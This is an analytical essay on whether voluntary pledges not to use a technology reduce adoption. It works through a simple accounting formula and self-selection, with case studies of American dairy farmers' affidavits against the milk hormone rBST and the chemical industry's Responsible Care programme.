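# How well voluntary pledges not to use a technology work

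## What a no-use pledge is, and what it means for one to work

A no-use pledge is a voluntary promise, usually signed or published, not to use, sell or release a given technology. American dairy farmers have signed pledges not to use a hormone that raises milk yields, and some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have promised to withhold models whose dangerous abilities exceed a stated level. Wait Until 8th, an American organisation, asks parents to pledge not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age fourteen, and had counted more than 130,000 pledges by October 2025.

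A signer is a person or organisation that makes the pledge, and a breach is any use of the technology by a signer while the pledge is in force. Adoption means any use of the technology, heavy or light, by signers or anyone else. A pledge works to the extent that it makes adoption lower than it would have been without the pledge. Counting signatures or breaches doesn't measure this, because neither count includes what the signers would have done if nobody had asked them to sign, or what everyone else did in response.

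### How a pledge differs from a law, a contract and a promise to act

A pledge not to use a technology applies only to those who sign it, whereas a law against the technology applies to everyone within its territory, and the state punishes those who break it. In *The Click-and-Commit World Order*, an article on pledges in international governance, Durkee (2025) defines pledges as individual promises that are not formally reciprocal and are not part of a bargained-for exchange. Because pledgers need authority only over themselves, companies, cities, universities and private individuals can all make pledges about problems on which only states could legislate. Enforcement is weaker than for a law because, according to Durkee, the only consequences of failing to deliver are reputational.

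Unlike a purchase contract, a pledge involves no exchange. If a dairy company pays a farmer extra for milk in exchange for not using a certain product, it can refuse the milk or sue if the farmer breaks the terms. The distinction is less clear in practice. The dairy farmers made their promises in affidavits to the companies that bought their milk, and many voluntary programmes reward their members in some way. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of voluntary environmental programmes, lists publicity, product labels, grants, tax rebates and lighter inspection among the inducements that governments have offered. A promise that brings a reward is still best treated as a pledge as long as the signer was free to refuse and could lawfully have kept using the technology.

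Most of the pledges that Durkee describes are promises to do something. The clothing retailer H&M, for example, promised to cut one broad class of its greenhouse gas emissions by 56% between its 2019 and 2030 financial years. A company that cuts emissions by 40% has kept much of such a promise and can publish the figure. But a single use breaches a no-use pledge, and a signer who keeps the pledge can point only to the absence of use, which is harder to prove. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), a book on goods that benefit all countries, likewise gives separate chapters to what states agree they ought not to do and what they agree they ought to do.

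The voluntary environmental programmes that economists and legal scholars have studied mostly ask firms to reduce a pollutant or improve a process, rather than stop using a technology. The methods of that research also apply to no-use pledges, but the effects may differ in size.

### How pledges differ from one another

Pledges vary in their terms, and the smartphone pledge is both collective and conditional. According to Wait Until 8th's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a parent's promise takes effect only once at least 10 families from the same school and grade have signed. The organisation then sends the group a list of the families and their email addresses. A parent who simply resolved to buy no phone would be making an individual pledge. The condition is there because much of the difficulty of abstaining comes from being the only family that does, and the organisation expects families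 who band together to reduce the pressure within the grade. A farmer or a company faces a similar difficulty when a competitor can use the technology to undercut them.

Some promises depend more strongly on rivals, and lapse when a rival seems to be going ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an enormously powerful chain reaction and vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought German scientists were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which by their account set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat's vow was private, but a published pledge with an escape clause for rivals' conduct has the same weakness, because whether it holds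 depends on the signer's estimate of what rivals are doing.

The parents' pledge also has an end date, after which a family may reassess. Other pledges claim to be permanent, but when no court can enforce a pledge, a signer can always withdraw, either by announcing it or by rewriting the text to remove the promise. Pledges also vary in scope. The parents' pledge covers only smartphones, so a signer may still buy the child a basic phone or a smartwatch, even though the organisation warns that some smartwatches give children access to inappropriate content. Use can move to whatever a pledge doesn't cover, which is one form of leakage.

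Pledges also differ in how compliance is checked. Wait Until 8th describes no checks, although other parents in the grade would probably notice a phone. Net Zero Space, a pledge campaign against orbital debris that Durkee describes, says on its website that it does not monitor compliance, and supporters can join by sending an email. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) similarly criticises the promises that 16 companies made to the American government for giving the public no way to verify any of them except a commitment on public reporting. By contrast, some of the environmental programmes in Coglianese and Nash's review use outside auditors, require members to disclose their performance, or expel those who fall behind.

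Strict terms tend to reduce a programme's membership. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox", in which the programmes with the greatest rewards attract the fewest firms because governments set demanding entry requirements for them. Performance Track, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scheme, offered recognition and lighter regulation to facilities with ambitious environmental commitments. At its peak in 2008, it had about 575 members out of a potential pool of hundreds of thousands.

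### Four quantities and one formula

How far a pledge changes adoption depends on four quantities:

- the share of the population who sign (*s*);
- adoption among signers (*a*);
- counterfactual adoption among signers, meaning the share of them who would have used the technology had there been no pledge (*c*);
- the change that the pledge causes in adoption among non-signers (*d*).

The change in total adoption is then:

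*s* × (*a* − *c*) + (1 − *s*) × *d*

A negative result means adoption fell. Investigators can count signers and try to count the users among them, but no survey can measure *c* or *d* directly, because both compare the actual world with one in which nobody offered the pledge.

The first half of the formula follows Coglianese and Nash, who treat the effectiveness of a voluntary programme as a function of how many firms join and the average effect on each, a framework they take from Coglianese and Borck (2009), in *Voluntary Environmental Programs*. A footnote sets aside effects on outsiders as weak at best. Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020), in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, give a reason to include them. They studied the EPA's 33/50 Program, which in the 1990s asked firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% and later by 50%. Knowledge of cleaner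 techniques can spread from members to non-members, and if non-members improve too, comparing the two groups makes the programme look weaker than it was. Zhou and colleagues found that an evaluation that ignores such spillovers can significantly underestimate what the programme achieved.

A mistaken counterfactual can push the estimate the other way. Coglianese and Nash report that Khanna and Damon credited 33/50 with cutting toxic releases by about 28% over its first three years, whereas Vidovic and Khanna dated most of the reductions to before the programme began. This suggests that firms joined to claim credit for what they had already done. If Vidovic and Khanna are right, *a* and *c* are close together, and the number of members matters little.

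Epidemiologists use the same accounting for vaccines, which also affect people who do not take them. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) restates a result from the statisticians Hudgens and Halloran. When a population goes from no vaccination to some share vaccinated, the overall effect equals that share times the total effect on the vaccinated, plus the remaining share times the indirect effect on the unvaccinated. Replacing vaccination with signing and infection with adoption gives the formula for pledges. Hudgens and Halloran defined their effects for trials that assign the vaccine at random, so that the vaccinated and the unvaccinated are alike at the start. But people choose whether to sign a pledge, so *c* must be the signers' own counterfactual, not an average for the whole population.

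Jia and colleagues also found in simulations that a vaccine's direct benefit to the vaccinated can exceed its overall benefit, for instance when transmission rises over time. Vaccine researchers commonly assume that it can't. A pledge may likewise do less good overall than it does among signers. If signers stop buying a product and its price drops, non-signers may buy more of it, and *d* is positive. But non-signers may instead imitate signers, or feel less pressure to keep up with them, and then *d* is negative.

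If a law was in prospect, any estimate of what would have happened without the pledge has to account for that law. Coglianese and Nash find that firms join voluntary programmes partly to stave off regulation, and Durkee warns that a pledge can give the public the impression that a problem is being dealt with and so weaken demand for binding rules. If a ban would have followed without the pledge, the pledge may have raised adoption, even though its signers used the technology less than before.

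### A hundred farms

Suppose that 100 farms could use a new product and 60 of them sign a pledge not to. If nobody had offered the pledge, 10 of those 60 would have used the product, but after signing, 4 do. Of the 40 farms that did not sign, 16 use the product, as they would have without the pledge.

A survey would find 40% adoption among non-signers and about 7% among signers, a gap of 33 percentage points. The pledge accounts for 10 of those points, because it lowered signers' adoption from about 17% to 7%. The other 23 come from self-selection, since farms that would not have used the technology anyway were more likely to sign. Among all 100 farms, the number of users falls from 26 to 20, which matches the formula: 0.6 × (−0.10) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.06, or 6 farms in 100.

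The compliance rate is also a poor guide. Of the 60 signers, 56 (93%) kept their word, but 50 of those would have avoided the product without a pledge. The pledge changed the conduct of 6 of the 10 farms that would otherwise have used the product. That is a respectable share, but an observer could not work it out from the compliance rate alone.

The calculation so far uses *d* = 0. The survey cannot confirm that value, because quite different histories could have produced the 16 users among the non-signers.

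| Non-signers who would have used the product without the pledge | All users without the pledge | All users with the pledge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 16 | 26 | 20 | −6 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | −10 |

In the top row, six non-signers took up the product because of the pledge, and this leakage cancels the whole gain. In the bottom row, four non-signers followed the signers' example. The gap between signers and non-signers is 33 points in every row. Counting farms also leaves out how much of the product each one uses. If the four signers who broke the pledge own the largest herds, the quantity in use may have fallen by much less than the number of users.

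### When a reduction is enough

The pledge in the example cuts the number of users by a little under a quarter and leaves 20 farms using the product. Whether that counts as success depends on how the harm varies with use. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished public goods whose supply is the sum of everyone's contributions from "weakest-link" goods, whose supply equals the smallest contribution. Anomaly (2009), in a *Book Review* of Barrett's work, illustrates the difference by noting that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas for their absence to spoil an effort against climate change, whereas eradicating polio requires every country.

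Harms from a technology divide in a similar way. If each farm's use of the product adds a similar amount of pollution to a river, six fewer users mean roughly a quarter less pollution. A pledge with some breaches and many non-signers is then still useful. Smartphones in a school grade probably work the same way, since each child without one eases the pressure on the rest.

If the product is an organism that spreads by itself, one release may do about as much damage as twenty or twenty-six. Bostrom and colleagues cite the European rabbit, which many people could have introduced to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 one grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Gene drives may pose the same problem today, because they pass an altered gene to nearly all of an organism's offspring and so spread it through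 a wild population.

If each of *N* actors has an independent probability *p* of going ahead, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. This can happen even when every actor means well, as in the model by Bostrom and colleagues, where each actor estimates the value of the act with some random error and proceeds if the estimate is positive. If the act's harm equals the typical size of the error (one standard deviation), the chance that at least one of four such actors mistakenly proceeds is about one half.

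A pledge can therefore cut total use sharply and still leave a release likely. Suppose 20 laboratories each have a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous organism in a given year, and 15 of them sign a pledge that lowers their own chance to 2%. The expected number of releasing laboratories falls by 60%, from 2 to 0.8, but the chance of at least one release falls only from 88% to 56%. Even if all 15 signers kept their word, the five outsiders alone would leave a 41% chance. The pledge still gains some delay, which is useful if somebody uses the time to prepare a defence or pass a law. The remaining risk comes from rare breaches and from capable actors who never signed. The number of such actors tends to rise as a technology gets cheaper, so a pledge that covers nearly every capable actor in one year may cover a minority of them some years later, even if no signer breaks its word.

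## Signed promises not to use a milk hormone: the case of American dairy farms

Recombinant bovine somatotropin (rBST) is a manufactured version of a natural cow growth hormone, and dairy farmers inject it into cows to raise milk yields. In the late 1970s Dale Bauman, an animal scientist at Cornell University, moved the gene for the hormone into a bacterium, which made cheap mass production possible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the product in November 1993, and the chemical company Monsanto began selling it as Posilac in February 1994. Butler and Henriques, in *Adoption and Diffusion of Biotechnology*, put the usual gain at 5 to 15 pounds of milk per cow per day of use.

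The hormone was controversial long before it reached farms. Opponents expected the extra milk to push down prices and ruin small farms, and worried about consumers and the health of the cows. Barham and Foltz, in *rBST Adoption in the United States*, call the dispute arguably the most intense public debate over an emerging farm technology in U.S. history. But American farmers who promised not to use rBST were giving up something the law allowed.

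### Why processors needed a farmer's word

Dairy processors buy raw milk from farms, and some of them wanted to sell milk from untreated cows to shoppers who objected to the hormone. They had no practical way of telling from the milk which farms had used it. Milk from untreated cows also contains somatotropin, as UW–Madison's *Dairy to handle BST milk* explains, and the FDA found no significant difference between the two kinds of milk. Processors therefore had to rely on what farmers told them. In Wisconsin, according to Barham, Jackson-Smith and Moon (2001), in *Use and Implications of Bovine Somatotropin for the Wisconsin Dairy Sector*, some processors had their suppliers sign statements that no cow in the herd was receiving rBST, which gave the processors a legal basis for labelling their milk "Farmer Certified BGH-Free". (BGH, for bovine growth hormone, is an older name for the same substance.)

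A signed statement supported the claim on a processor's label even if the farmer had never considered using rBST. Processors therefore had no particular reason to seek out the farmers whose behavior a pledge would change.

Oakhurst Dairy, the largest dairy in Maine, ran the best-known scheme. It printed "Our Farmers' Pledge: No Artificial Growth Hormones" on every carton. According to Mother Jones' *Monsanto vs. the Milkman* (2004), its owner, Stanley Bennett, had spent a decade persuading Maine farmers to give up the hormone. Dairy Foods' *Monsanto Objects to Hormone Claim* (2003) reported that Oakhurst also paid them a bonus for not using it. The pledge seems to have helped milk sales. eFeedLink (2003), an agricultural news site, reported that they had risen 10% in each of the three years since the label appeared, though other things may have contributed.

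Monsanto sued Oakhurst on 3 July 2003 (Jackson, 2003, *Why the First Amendment Protects a New England Dairy's Right*). It claimed that Oakhurst's label misled shoppers by implying that milk from untreated cows was better, but did not accuse the dairy's farmers of secretly using the hormone. Bennett replied, in a statement quoted by Science News, that Oakhurst made no claims about the science and that customers had a right to know what went into producing their milk. Monsanto had sued two small dairies in Illinois and Texas on similar grounds in 1994 and, according to Dairy Foods, settled with both out of court.

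The Oakhurst case also ended in a settlement, signed in December 2003. Oakhurst kept its pledge but added "used" after "Hormones", so that the label described how farmers had treated their cows. It also added a line at the bottom of the label: "FDA states: No significant difference in milk from cows treated with artificial growth hormones" (Murphy, 2003, *Oakhurst to alter its label*). Neither change affected what the farmers had promised.

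Oakhurst's history doesn't show how much its pledge reduced rBST use. In a later company statement, published in FoodIngredientsFirst's *Oakhurst Dairy*, Bennett said the dairy had never had artificial growth hormones. If so, there is no earlier period of use to compare with the years of the pledge. Oakhurst's suppliers may have avoided rBST because of the bonus and Bennett's persuasion, or because few of them wanted it.

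### What a Wisconsin farmer swears

Wisconsin's rules include a model form for these promises, the Wisconsin Department of Agriculture, Trade and Consumer Protection's *Sample Producer Affidavit* (2004). The farmer names the plant that receives the milk and certifies four things:

1. No animals on the farm are currently receiving rBST.
2. No animals on the farm have received it within the past 30 days.
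3. The farmer will give the buyer of the milk written notice at least 30 days before starting to use it.
4. The farmer will not sell milk from animals added to the herd if they may have received rBST within the previous 30 days.

The farmer then declares under oath, before a notary, that the statement is true to the best of his or her knowledge.

The first two clauses describe the present and the recent past. Farmers give the injections every two weeks, so a regular user needs to skip only two rounds before signing. Someone who stopped at the end of May could truthfully sign at the beginning of July, even after years of use. The fourth clause applies to cows bought from a herd that used the hormone. A farmer may buy these cows but must keep their milk off the market until 30 days have passed since any possible treatment.

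Only the third clause governs future use of rBST on the farmer's own herd, and it does not commit the farmer to abstain permanently. A farmer who signs in January, gives notice on 1 March and starts injecting on 31 March has withdrawn from the pledge without breaching it. A farmer would breach it by injecting without giving notice, or by signing while still using the hormone. The notice period gives the processor a month to find other milk or change its label. The form does not oblige the processor to keep buying from the farm, and the prospect of losing a buyer may deter use more than the clause does.

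Farmers can easily leave the promise, so it matters how often they have to renew it. Wisconsin required a new affidavit every year from every farm supplying a plant that labelled its products rBST-free. In a 2019 proposal to drop the annual renewal, the Wisconsin Department of Agriculture, Trade and Consumer Protection noted that no other state had such a rule. Elsewhere, a farmer signed once, and again only after changing plants or after starting and then stopping rBST use. The form has no clause on payment, inspection or penalties, so farmers and processors arranged any premium separately.

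### How many farms used the hormone

Economists had expected most farms to adopt rBST. An (2008), in *The Adoption and Disadoption of Recombinant Bovine Somatotropin*, lists forecasts of 63 to 85%, 70% and 98% from studies published between 1984 and 1989. Actual adoption was far lower. In surveys reported by Barham and colleagues, 1.8% of Wisconsin dairy farms used rBST in 1994, 6.6% in 1995, 11.8% in 1997 and 15.4% in 1999. Nationally, An reports that about 17% of conventional dairies used it in 2005 and cites an earlier study with the same figure for 2000, so adoption had apparently levelled off.

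Many farmers tried the hormone and gave it up. The table combines the Wisconsin and national surveys with Butler and Henriques's survey in California and Foltz and Chang's in Connecticut (*The Adoption and Profitability of rbST on Connecticut Dairy Farms*, 2001). The last column shows the farms that had stopped using rBST as a share of all farms that had ever used it.

| Place and year | Farms surveyed | Using rBST | Ever-users who had stopped |
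|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1994 | 183 | 18% | 22% |
| California, 1997–98 | 584 | 28% | 39% |
| Connecticut, 1999 | 122 | 30% | 23% |
| Wisconsin, 1999 | 766 | 15% | about 25% |
| United States, 2005 | 1,426 | 17% | 29% |

Large farms were more likely to use the hormone, so the share of farms using it understates the share of cows in herds that used it. Barham and Foltz, using Monsanto's data, report that 35% of the country's cows were in herds that used rBST in 2001. Farmers typically treated about half of a herd at a time, so roughly 17% of all cows were receiving it.

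An adoption rate can also rise without any farmer taking up the technology. In Wisconsin the rate rose by 133% between 1995 and 1999, but the number of farms using rBST rose by only 84%, from about 1,800 to 3,300. A fifth of the state's dairy farms closed in those years, and most of those had not used rBST. Barham and colleagues attribute the closures mainly to the retirement of older farmers with small herds rather than to competition from farms that used rBST.

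Estimates of use also depend on how a survey defines a user. *Technology Adoption* (Butler 2003), a draft report on a January 2002 survey of California dairies, counts 45% of respondents as users, with 27% regular and 18% irregular. But at least half of the irregular users were treating no cows at the time, so at most about 36% of respondents were then using rBST. A farmer who had tried rBST and dropped it would count as a user in that survey but as a non-user in the Wisconsin poll, and would be eligible to sign an affidavit.

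### How the early schemes weakened and most processors later refused treated milk

When rBST went on sale, many Wisconsin processors of drinking milk responded to pressure from shoppers and retailers by labelling their milk as coming from untreated cows. Public interest faded within a few years. Barham and colleagues observed that by 2001 processors were using milk from treated cows and were less likely to ask farmers not to use rBST. Labels remained prominent in California.

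The University of Wisconsin's own dairy plant also announced that it would no longer certify that its milk came from untreated herds. It had sought such milk since the controversy began but had never advertised this. In the announcement, UW–Madison reported that most plants supplying the state's drinking milk had found it increasingly difficult to keep the two kinds of milk apart and had stopped guaranteeing that all of it came from untreated herds. Processors blamed wider acceptance of the hormone and farmers' reluctance to sign notarised affidavits. Some farmers who weren't using rBST may have disliked swearing an oath for a buyer, so a refusal to sign is poor evidence of use.

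In these accounts, the schemes weakened because processors stopped asking for pledges, not because farmers broke them. Processors had wanted the pledges so they could sell milk to worried shoppers, and when the worry subsided they had little reason to pay for separate collection.

Demand for milk from untreated cows then returned on a larger scale. *Will rBST RIP?* (Phillips, October 2006) noted reports that Dean Foods, HP Hood and other big processors were turning away from the hormone. According to Prepared Foods, Starbucks had already stopped using milk from treated cows in several regions, which made up 37% of its dairy volume. California Dairies, a large cooperative, set a date for its members to stop using the hormone because retailers such as Safeway and Vons wanted milk from untreated cows. Its chief executive told AgWired that demand had exceeded supply.

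Kay Carter, who had 180 cows, signed the affidavit at his processor's request when his Idaho cooperative gave up rBST, but he told AgProud, a farming news site, that he had not used the hormone for years. He had heard that more than 160 fellow members had to stop using it. If that's right, the promise made a big difference on their farms but none on his. Carter also said that three months after the switch he had yet to see much of a premium.

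Wisconsin's processors followed about a decade later. Hutjens (2016), in *Truth and consequences*, reported that Wisconsin dairy farmers had received notice that they could not use rBST from January 2017. The figure in the title of WPR's *Close To 90 Percent Of Wisconsin Milk Will Be rBST Free* (2017) is an estimate for 2018 by John Umhoefer, head of the state's cheese makers' association. One cooperative, Foremost Farms, switched because makers of infant formula wanted whey from untreated cows. Umhoefer expected the bonus for farmers to disappear as untreated milk became "just ordinary milk". Processors pay extra only while such milk is scarce, so farmers can expect a smaller bonus as more of them sign.

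By this stage the promise was barely voluntary. A farmer could still lawfully inject cows, but might have trouble selling the milk. In 2019 the Wisconsin Department of Agriculture, Trade and Consumer Protection reported that processors were asking nearly all of the state's 7,000-plus Grade A milk producers to sign every year. The department still had the four-clause form in its code in July 2025. It is unclear how many farms use the hormone today, because the affidavits show only how many farmers signed.

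### The missing comparison between signers and non-signers

The main survey reports from California and Wisconsin do not compare rBST use among farmers who had signed an affidavit with use among those who had not. That comparison would be the most direct evidence of whether the pledges worked.

Butler's 2002 survey of California producers comes closest to measuring whether farmers kept these promises, but it doesn't report how many had signed one or how many signers used rBST. Of about 1,700 producers surveyed, 524 replied. Of these, 27% described themselves as regular users, 18% as irregular users, 9% as possible future users and 46% as people who would never use it. Butler mentions that many creameries had asked producers not to use rBST and that some required an affidavit. Farmers who answered "never" may have been keeping a promise, acting on conviction or considering the costs. In that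 group, 34% cited poor cost-effectiveness and 36% cited bad reports from other producers.

More than 80% of the committed non-users who gave a date had decided against the hormone by the end of 1996, and about a third had done so in 1988, six years before it went on sale. Many later signers had therefore probably already ruled it out. Buyers could still have influenced the early decisions, since at least three California creameries had issued statements by 1988 about accepting milk from treated cows.

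In the earlier California surveys, Butler and Henriques asked producers whether they were using rBST, had ever used it and why they had stopped, or were considering it for the future. They report no question about affidavits. They also tested whether farm characteristics such as herd size, milk yield and computer use could separate users from non-users, here counting anyone who had ever used rBST as a user. The method misclassified 91 of the 245 non-users as users and 42 of the 228 users as non-users. Pledges may have kept some of those 91 farms from using rBST, but their owners may equally have abstained out of conviction or doubts about profit.

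Barham and colleagues mailed their 1999 survey to a random sample of more than 1,600 Wisconsin dairy farmers, and about half replied. They asked, "Do you currently use Posilac (rBST or BGH) on any milking cows?" Respondents also described their herds, equipment, labour and education. The report doesn't link their answers to the buyers of their milk or to any promises the farmers had made.

The researchers inferred the link between hormone use and supplying sellers of milk from untreated cows; these surveys did not measure it directly. Barham and colleagues thought that farmers' decisions probably depended in part on whether there was a local market for such milk. They also thought it reasonable to assume that some of the growth in use occurred because processors had stopped asking farmers to abstain. Both judgements are plausible, but the Wisconsin report does not give separate adoption rates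 for farms that supplied labelled and unlabelled milk.

A comparison of signers with non-signers would have been hard to interpret in any case. In the 1990s there were plenty of non-signers, but farmers who disliked the hormone or had no use for it were presumably readier to sign, so a difference in hormone use might not have been due to the pledge. By 2019 nearly every Wisconsin producer was asked to sign, so signers were no longer an unusual group, but hardly any non-signers remained.

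### Would most farmers have done without it anyway?

rBST did little to raise a typical farm's profits, which explains its low adoption more simply than pledges do. A cow that gives more milk needs more feed and care, and the farmer also has to pay for the hormone.

Foltz and Chang studied the effect of the hormone rBST on milk output and profit in Connecticut, where 124 of the state's 245 dairy farms answered their 1999 survey. Users had larger and better-equipped farms, so in a simple comparison the effects of good management would have looked like effects of the hormone. The researchers first estimated each farm's likelihood of using rBST from its characteristics, then related that estimate to milk output and profit. In one version of the analysis, use raised yearly output by about 4,100 pounds per cow, or over 20%. It did not raise profit in any version. One estimate was a loss of $507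 per cow, but it was only weakly significant, and the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero when the researchers accounted for other technologies separately. The profit data came from 1998, when high milk prices should have favoured the hormone.

Other studies had similar results. An cites work in New York and a nationally representative study, neither of which found a significant gain in profit. In a Wisconsin study that An also cites, 82% of farmers who had stopped using rBST said it was not cost-effective for them. In An's own national data, users had an operating loss of $3.31 per hundredweight of milk, compared with $10.88 for non-users, but An warns that this difference doesn't establish that the hormone raised profits. These studies mostly estimate average effects, so some well-run farms may still have earned a good return from rBST. Those are the farms for which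 a promise not to use it would have been costly.

Herd size explains much of the remaining difference in rBST use between farms. In Wisconsin in 1999, 5% of farms with fewer than 50 cows used rBST, against 75% of those with more than 200. Only 3% of the farms surveyed were that large, so they accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the 15.4% overall adoption rate. Herd size partly reflects how a farm is run. Treated cows lose condition unless they get a steady supply of well-balanced feed, and larger farms more often had the equipment and records to manage this. Among Wisconsin farms with specialised labour and intensive feeding, 36% used the hormone, compared with 8% of traditional family operations. *rBST Use Among U.S. Dairy Farmers* (Barham, Foltz and colleagues, 2002) compared several states and found that herd size strongly predicted use in the Northeast, the Upper Midwest and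 the West.

Pledges could have achieved little on small farms. Fewer than 3% of American dairies with under 50 animals used rBST in 2005, according to An. If 100 such farms had all signed a pledge and kept it, two or three would have had to stop using the hormone, compared with about 45 of 100 farms with more than 1,000 animals. Both figures are probably somewhat low, because some farms had already signed by 2005 and might otherwise have used rBST. Even so, a processor that collected its affidavits mainly from small farms could report nearly perfect compliance while changing very little.

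Fear of losing customers also discouraged farmers, even before milk from treated cows was on general sale. In Butler's yearly survey, the share of California producers who expected to use rBST fell from 55% in 1988 to 30% in 1993. UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture division, reports that many respondents thought the industry was sceptical mainly because it worried about consumers' reactions. Barham and colleagues point out that the forecasters also hadn't foreseen a separate market for milk from untreated cows. The gap between a forecast of 98% and an outcome of 17% thus reflects disappointing profits and worries about customers as well as any effect of the pledges, so it can't be used to estimate that effect.

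Disappointing profits also cannot explain why farmers who were still using rBST stopped when their processor told them to. The 160 members of Carter's cooperative had presumably found it worth using until then. After the large processors had begun refusing milk from treated cows, a survey by An and Butler found rBST on the smallest share of California dairies since 1994 (quoted in Bunting 2010, *Predictions*). This also suggests that the promises reduced use, but the before-and-after comparison has no unaffected group. Prices could have caused part of the fall, since Butler and Henriques note that rBST pays on fewer farms when milk is cheap or feed is expensive. Still, the evidence that promises reduced use is stronger for the later period, when a farmer who refused to sign could lose the buyer, than for the 1990s, when a farmer who wanted to use the hormone could more easily sell to someone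 else.

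## Separating the effect of a pledge from the kind of people who sign it

A survey that finds less adoption among signers than among non-signers mixes the effect of the pledge with self-selection. If *n* is adoption among non-signers, and *a* and *c* are again signers' adoption with and without the pledge, the gap is:

*a* − *n* = (*a* − *c*) + (*c* − *n*)

The first term is the effect of the pledge, which is −10 percentage points in the example of the 100 farms. The second is self-selection, which is −23 points. A survey can't measure *c*, so separating the two terms requires other evidence.

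### Who finds it worthwhile to sign

If a processor pays farmers a bonus for pledging not to use a product, and can catch anyone who cheats, a farm will sign when the bonus is worth more than the profit it would give up. Farms that would lose money on the product give up nothing, so they sign for any bonus. If 60% of the farms in a district are like this and the bonus is one dollar, those farms sign and the rest don't. A survey would then find perfect compliance and a 100-point gap in use between signers and non-signers, even though the pledge changed no farm's behavior.

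A larger bonus attracts farms that would have made a modest profit from the product, and only these farms change their behavior. But the processor can't tell which farms they are, so it has to pay every farm that signs. If a bonus of $50 a cow raises the share of farms signing from 60% to 75%, the processor pays 75 of every 100 farms to change the behavior of 15. If all herds are the same size, that comes to $250 for each cow on a farm that changes.

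*The Empirical Impact of Bovine Somatotropin on a Group of New York Dairy Farms* (Stefanides and Tauer, 1998) shows which farmers would have found a pledge not to use the hormone rBST expensive. The study followed 211 farms from 1993, the year before rBST went on sale, to 1995. As in Wisconsin, larger farms were more likely to adopt it, and so were those with higher milk yields, a milking parlour or a principal operator educated beyond high school. A farm with ten more cows than the average of 131 was about 1.2 percentage points more likely to adopt it. Most farms that had not used rBST in 1994 did not start in 1995 either, so what a farm did before signing a pledge is probably a good guide to what it would have done without one.

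Other differences are harder to measure. According to Coglianese and Nash, members of the EPA's Performance Track scheme had stronger support from managers for joining than non-members did, and identified more closely with environmental excellence. Such firms might well have improved without the scheme, but neither trait appears in ordinary business records.

Heavy users may also have reasons to sign. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, argue that membership of an industry programme can work like insurance, because after an accident a firm can cite its membership as evidence that it took care. Firms with poor records have the most to gain from this if outsiders can't easily check what they do. Signers may then look worse than non-signers even if the pledge works. Suppose that 60% of signers would have used a technology without a pledge and 45% use it with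 one, while 30% of non-signers use it. The signers' rate is 15 points higher than the non-signers' rate, although the pledge cut it by 15 points.

Mexico's Clean Industry Program probably attracted members of this kind. Firms that joined paid an outside auditor to find breaches of environmental law and agreed a plan to correct them, in return for two years without inspections. The programme tended to attract larger and dirtier plants that had been fined before. After the two years, members and non-members were equally likely to be fined. Coglianese and Nash point out that this may still be a good result if members would otherwise have broken the law more often than non-members.

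Whether a pledge attracts light or heavy users of a technology therefore depends on what signers gain and how easily others can detect a breach. A dairy affidavit that earns a small bonus probably appeals most to farmers who have no use for the hormone. A pledge that mainly quiets critics and that nobody checks may appeal more to heavy users.

### Responsible Care in the American chemical industry

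Both possibilities matter for Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry's trade association created in October 1989. The industry's reputation had suffered badly, mainly because of an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands. Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contain more than 100 management practices. The codes called for continuing reductions in waste and releases, but each firm decided how large its reductions should be and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

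A simple comparison over time would have made the programme look more effective than it was. Between 1987 and 1996, toxic emissions, weighted by how poisonous each chemical is, fell by nearly 50% across the whole industry. The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, still publishes figures for its members. Its *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* lists a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants and a 14% decrease in greenhouse gas intensity. Such figures don't show what the same companies would have done outside the programme.

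King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the emissions that federal law requires factories to report. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit, then measured how far each facility was above or below that level. Firms were more likely to be members in 1990 if they were dirty by this standard, operated in dirtier branches of the industry, were larger, or had better-known names. The researchers measured how well known the names were by asking business students which companies and brands they recognised.

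After 1990, members improved their relative emissions slightly more slowly than non-members. The difference was 0.045 points a year at firm level, on a measure whose annual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.40. King and Lenox repeated the analysis with fixed effects, which remove differences between firms that stay constant over time. The estimate remained negative but was no longer statistically significant. With fixed effects, only firms that joined or left during the period provide information about membership, and few did, since membership grew only from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. They therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped.

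King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1990, the annual rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members. Members may have made less effort once they had the programme's protection. Another possibility, which King and Lenox suggest, is that Responsible Care drew critics' attention to the firms outside it, and those firms then cut their emissions. If so, the comparison understates the programme's benefit, as with the spillovers in the 33/50 Program.

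In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger questioned these results for two reasons. Nobody knew in advance whether self-selection made members look better or worse, and King and Lenox's data on changes in production were unreliable. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report a production ratio of 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the number of employees instead, and covered 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001.

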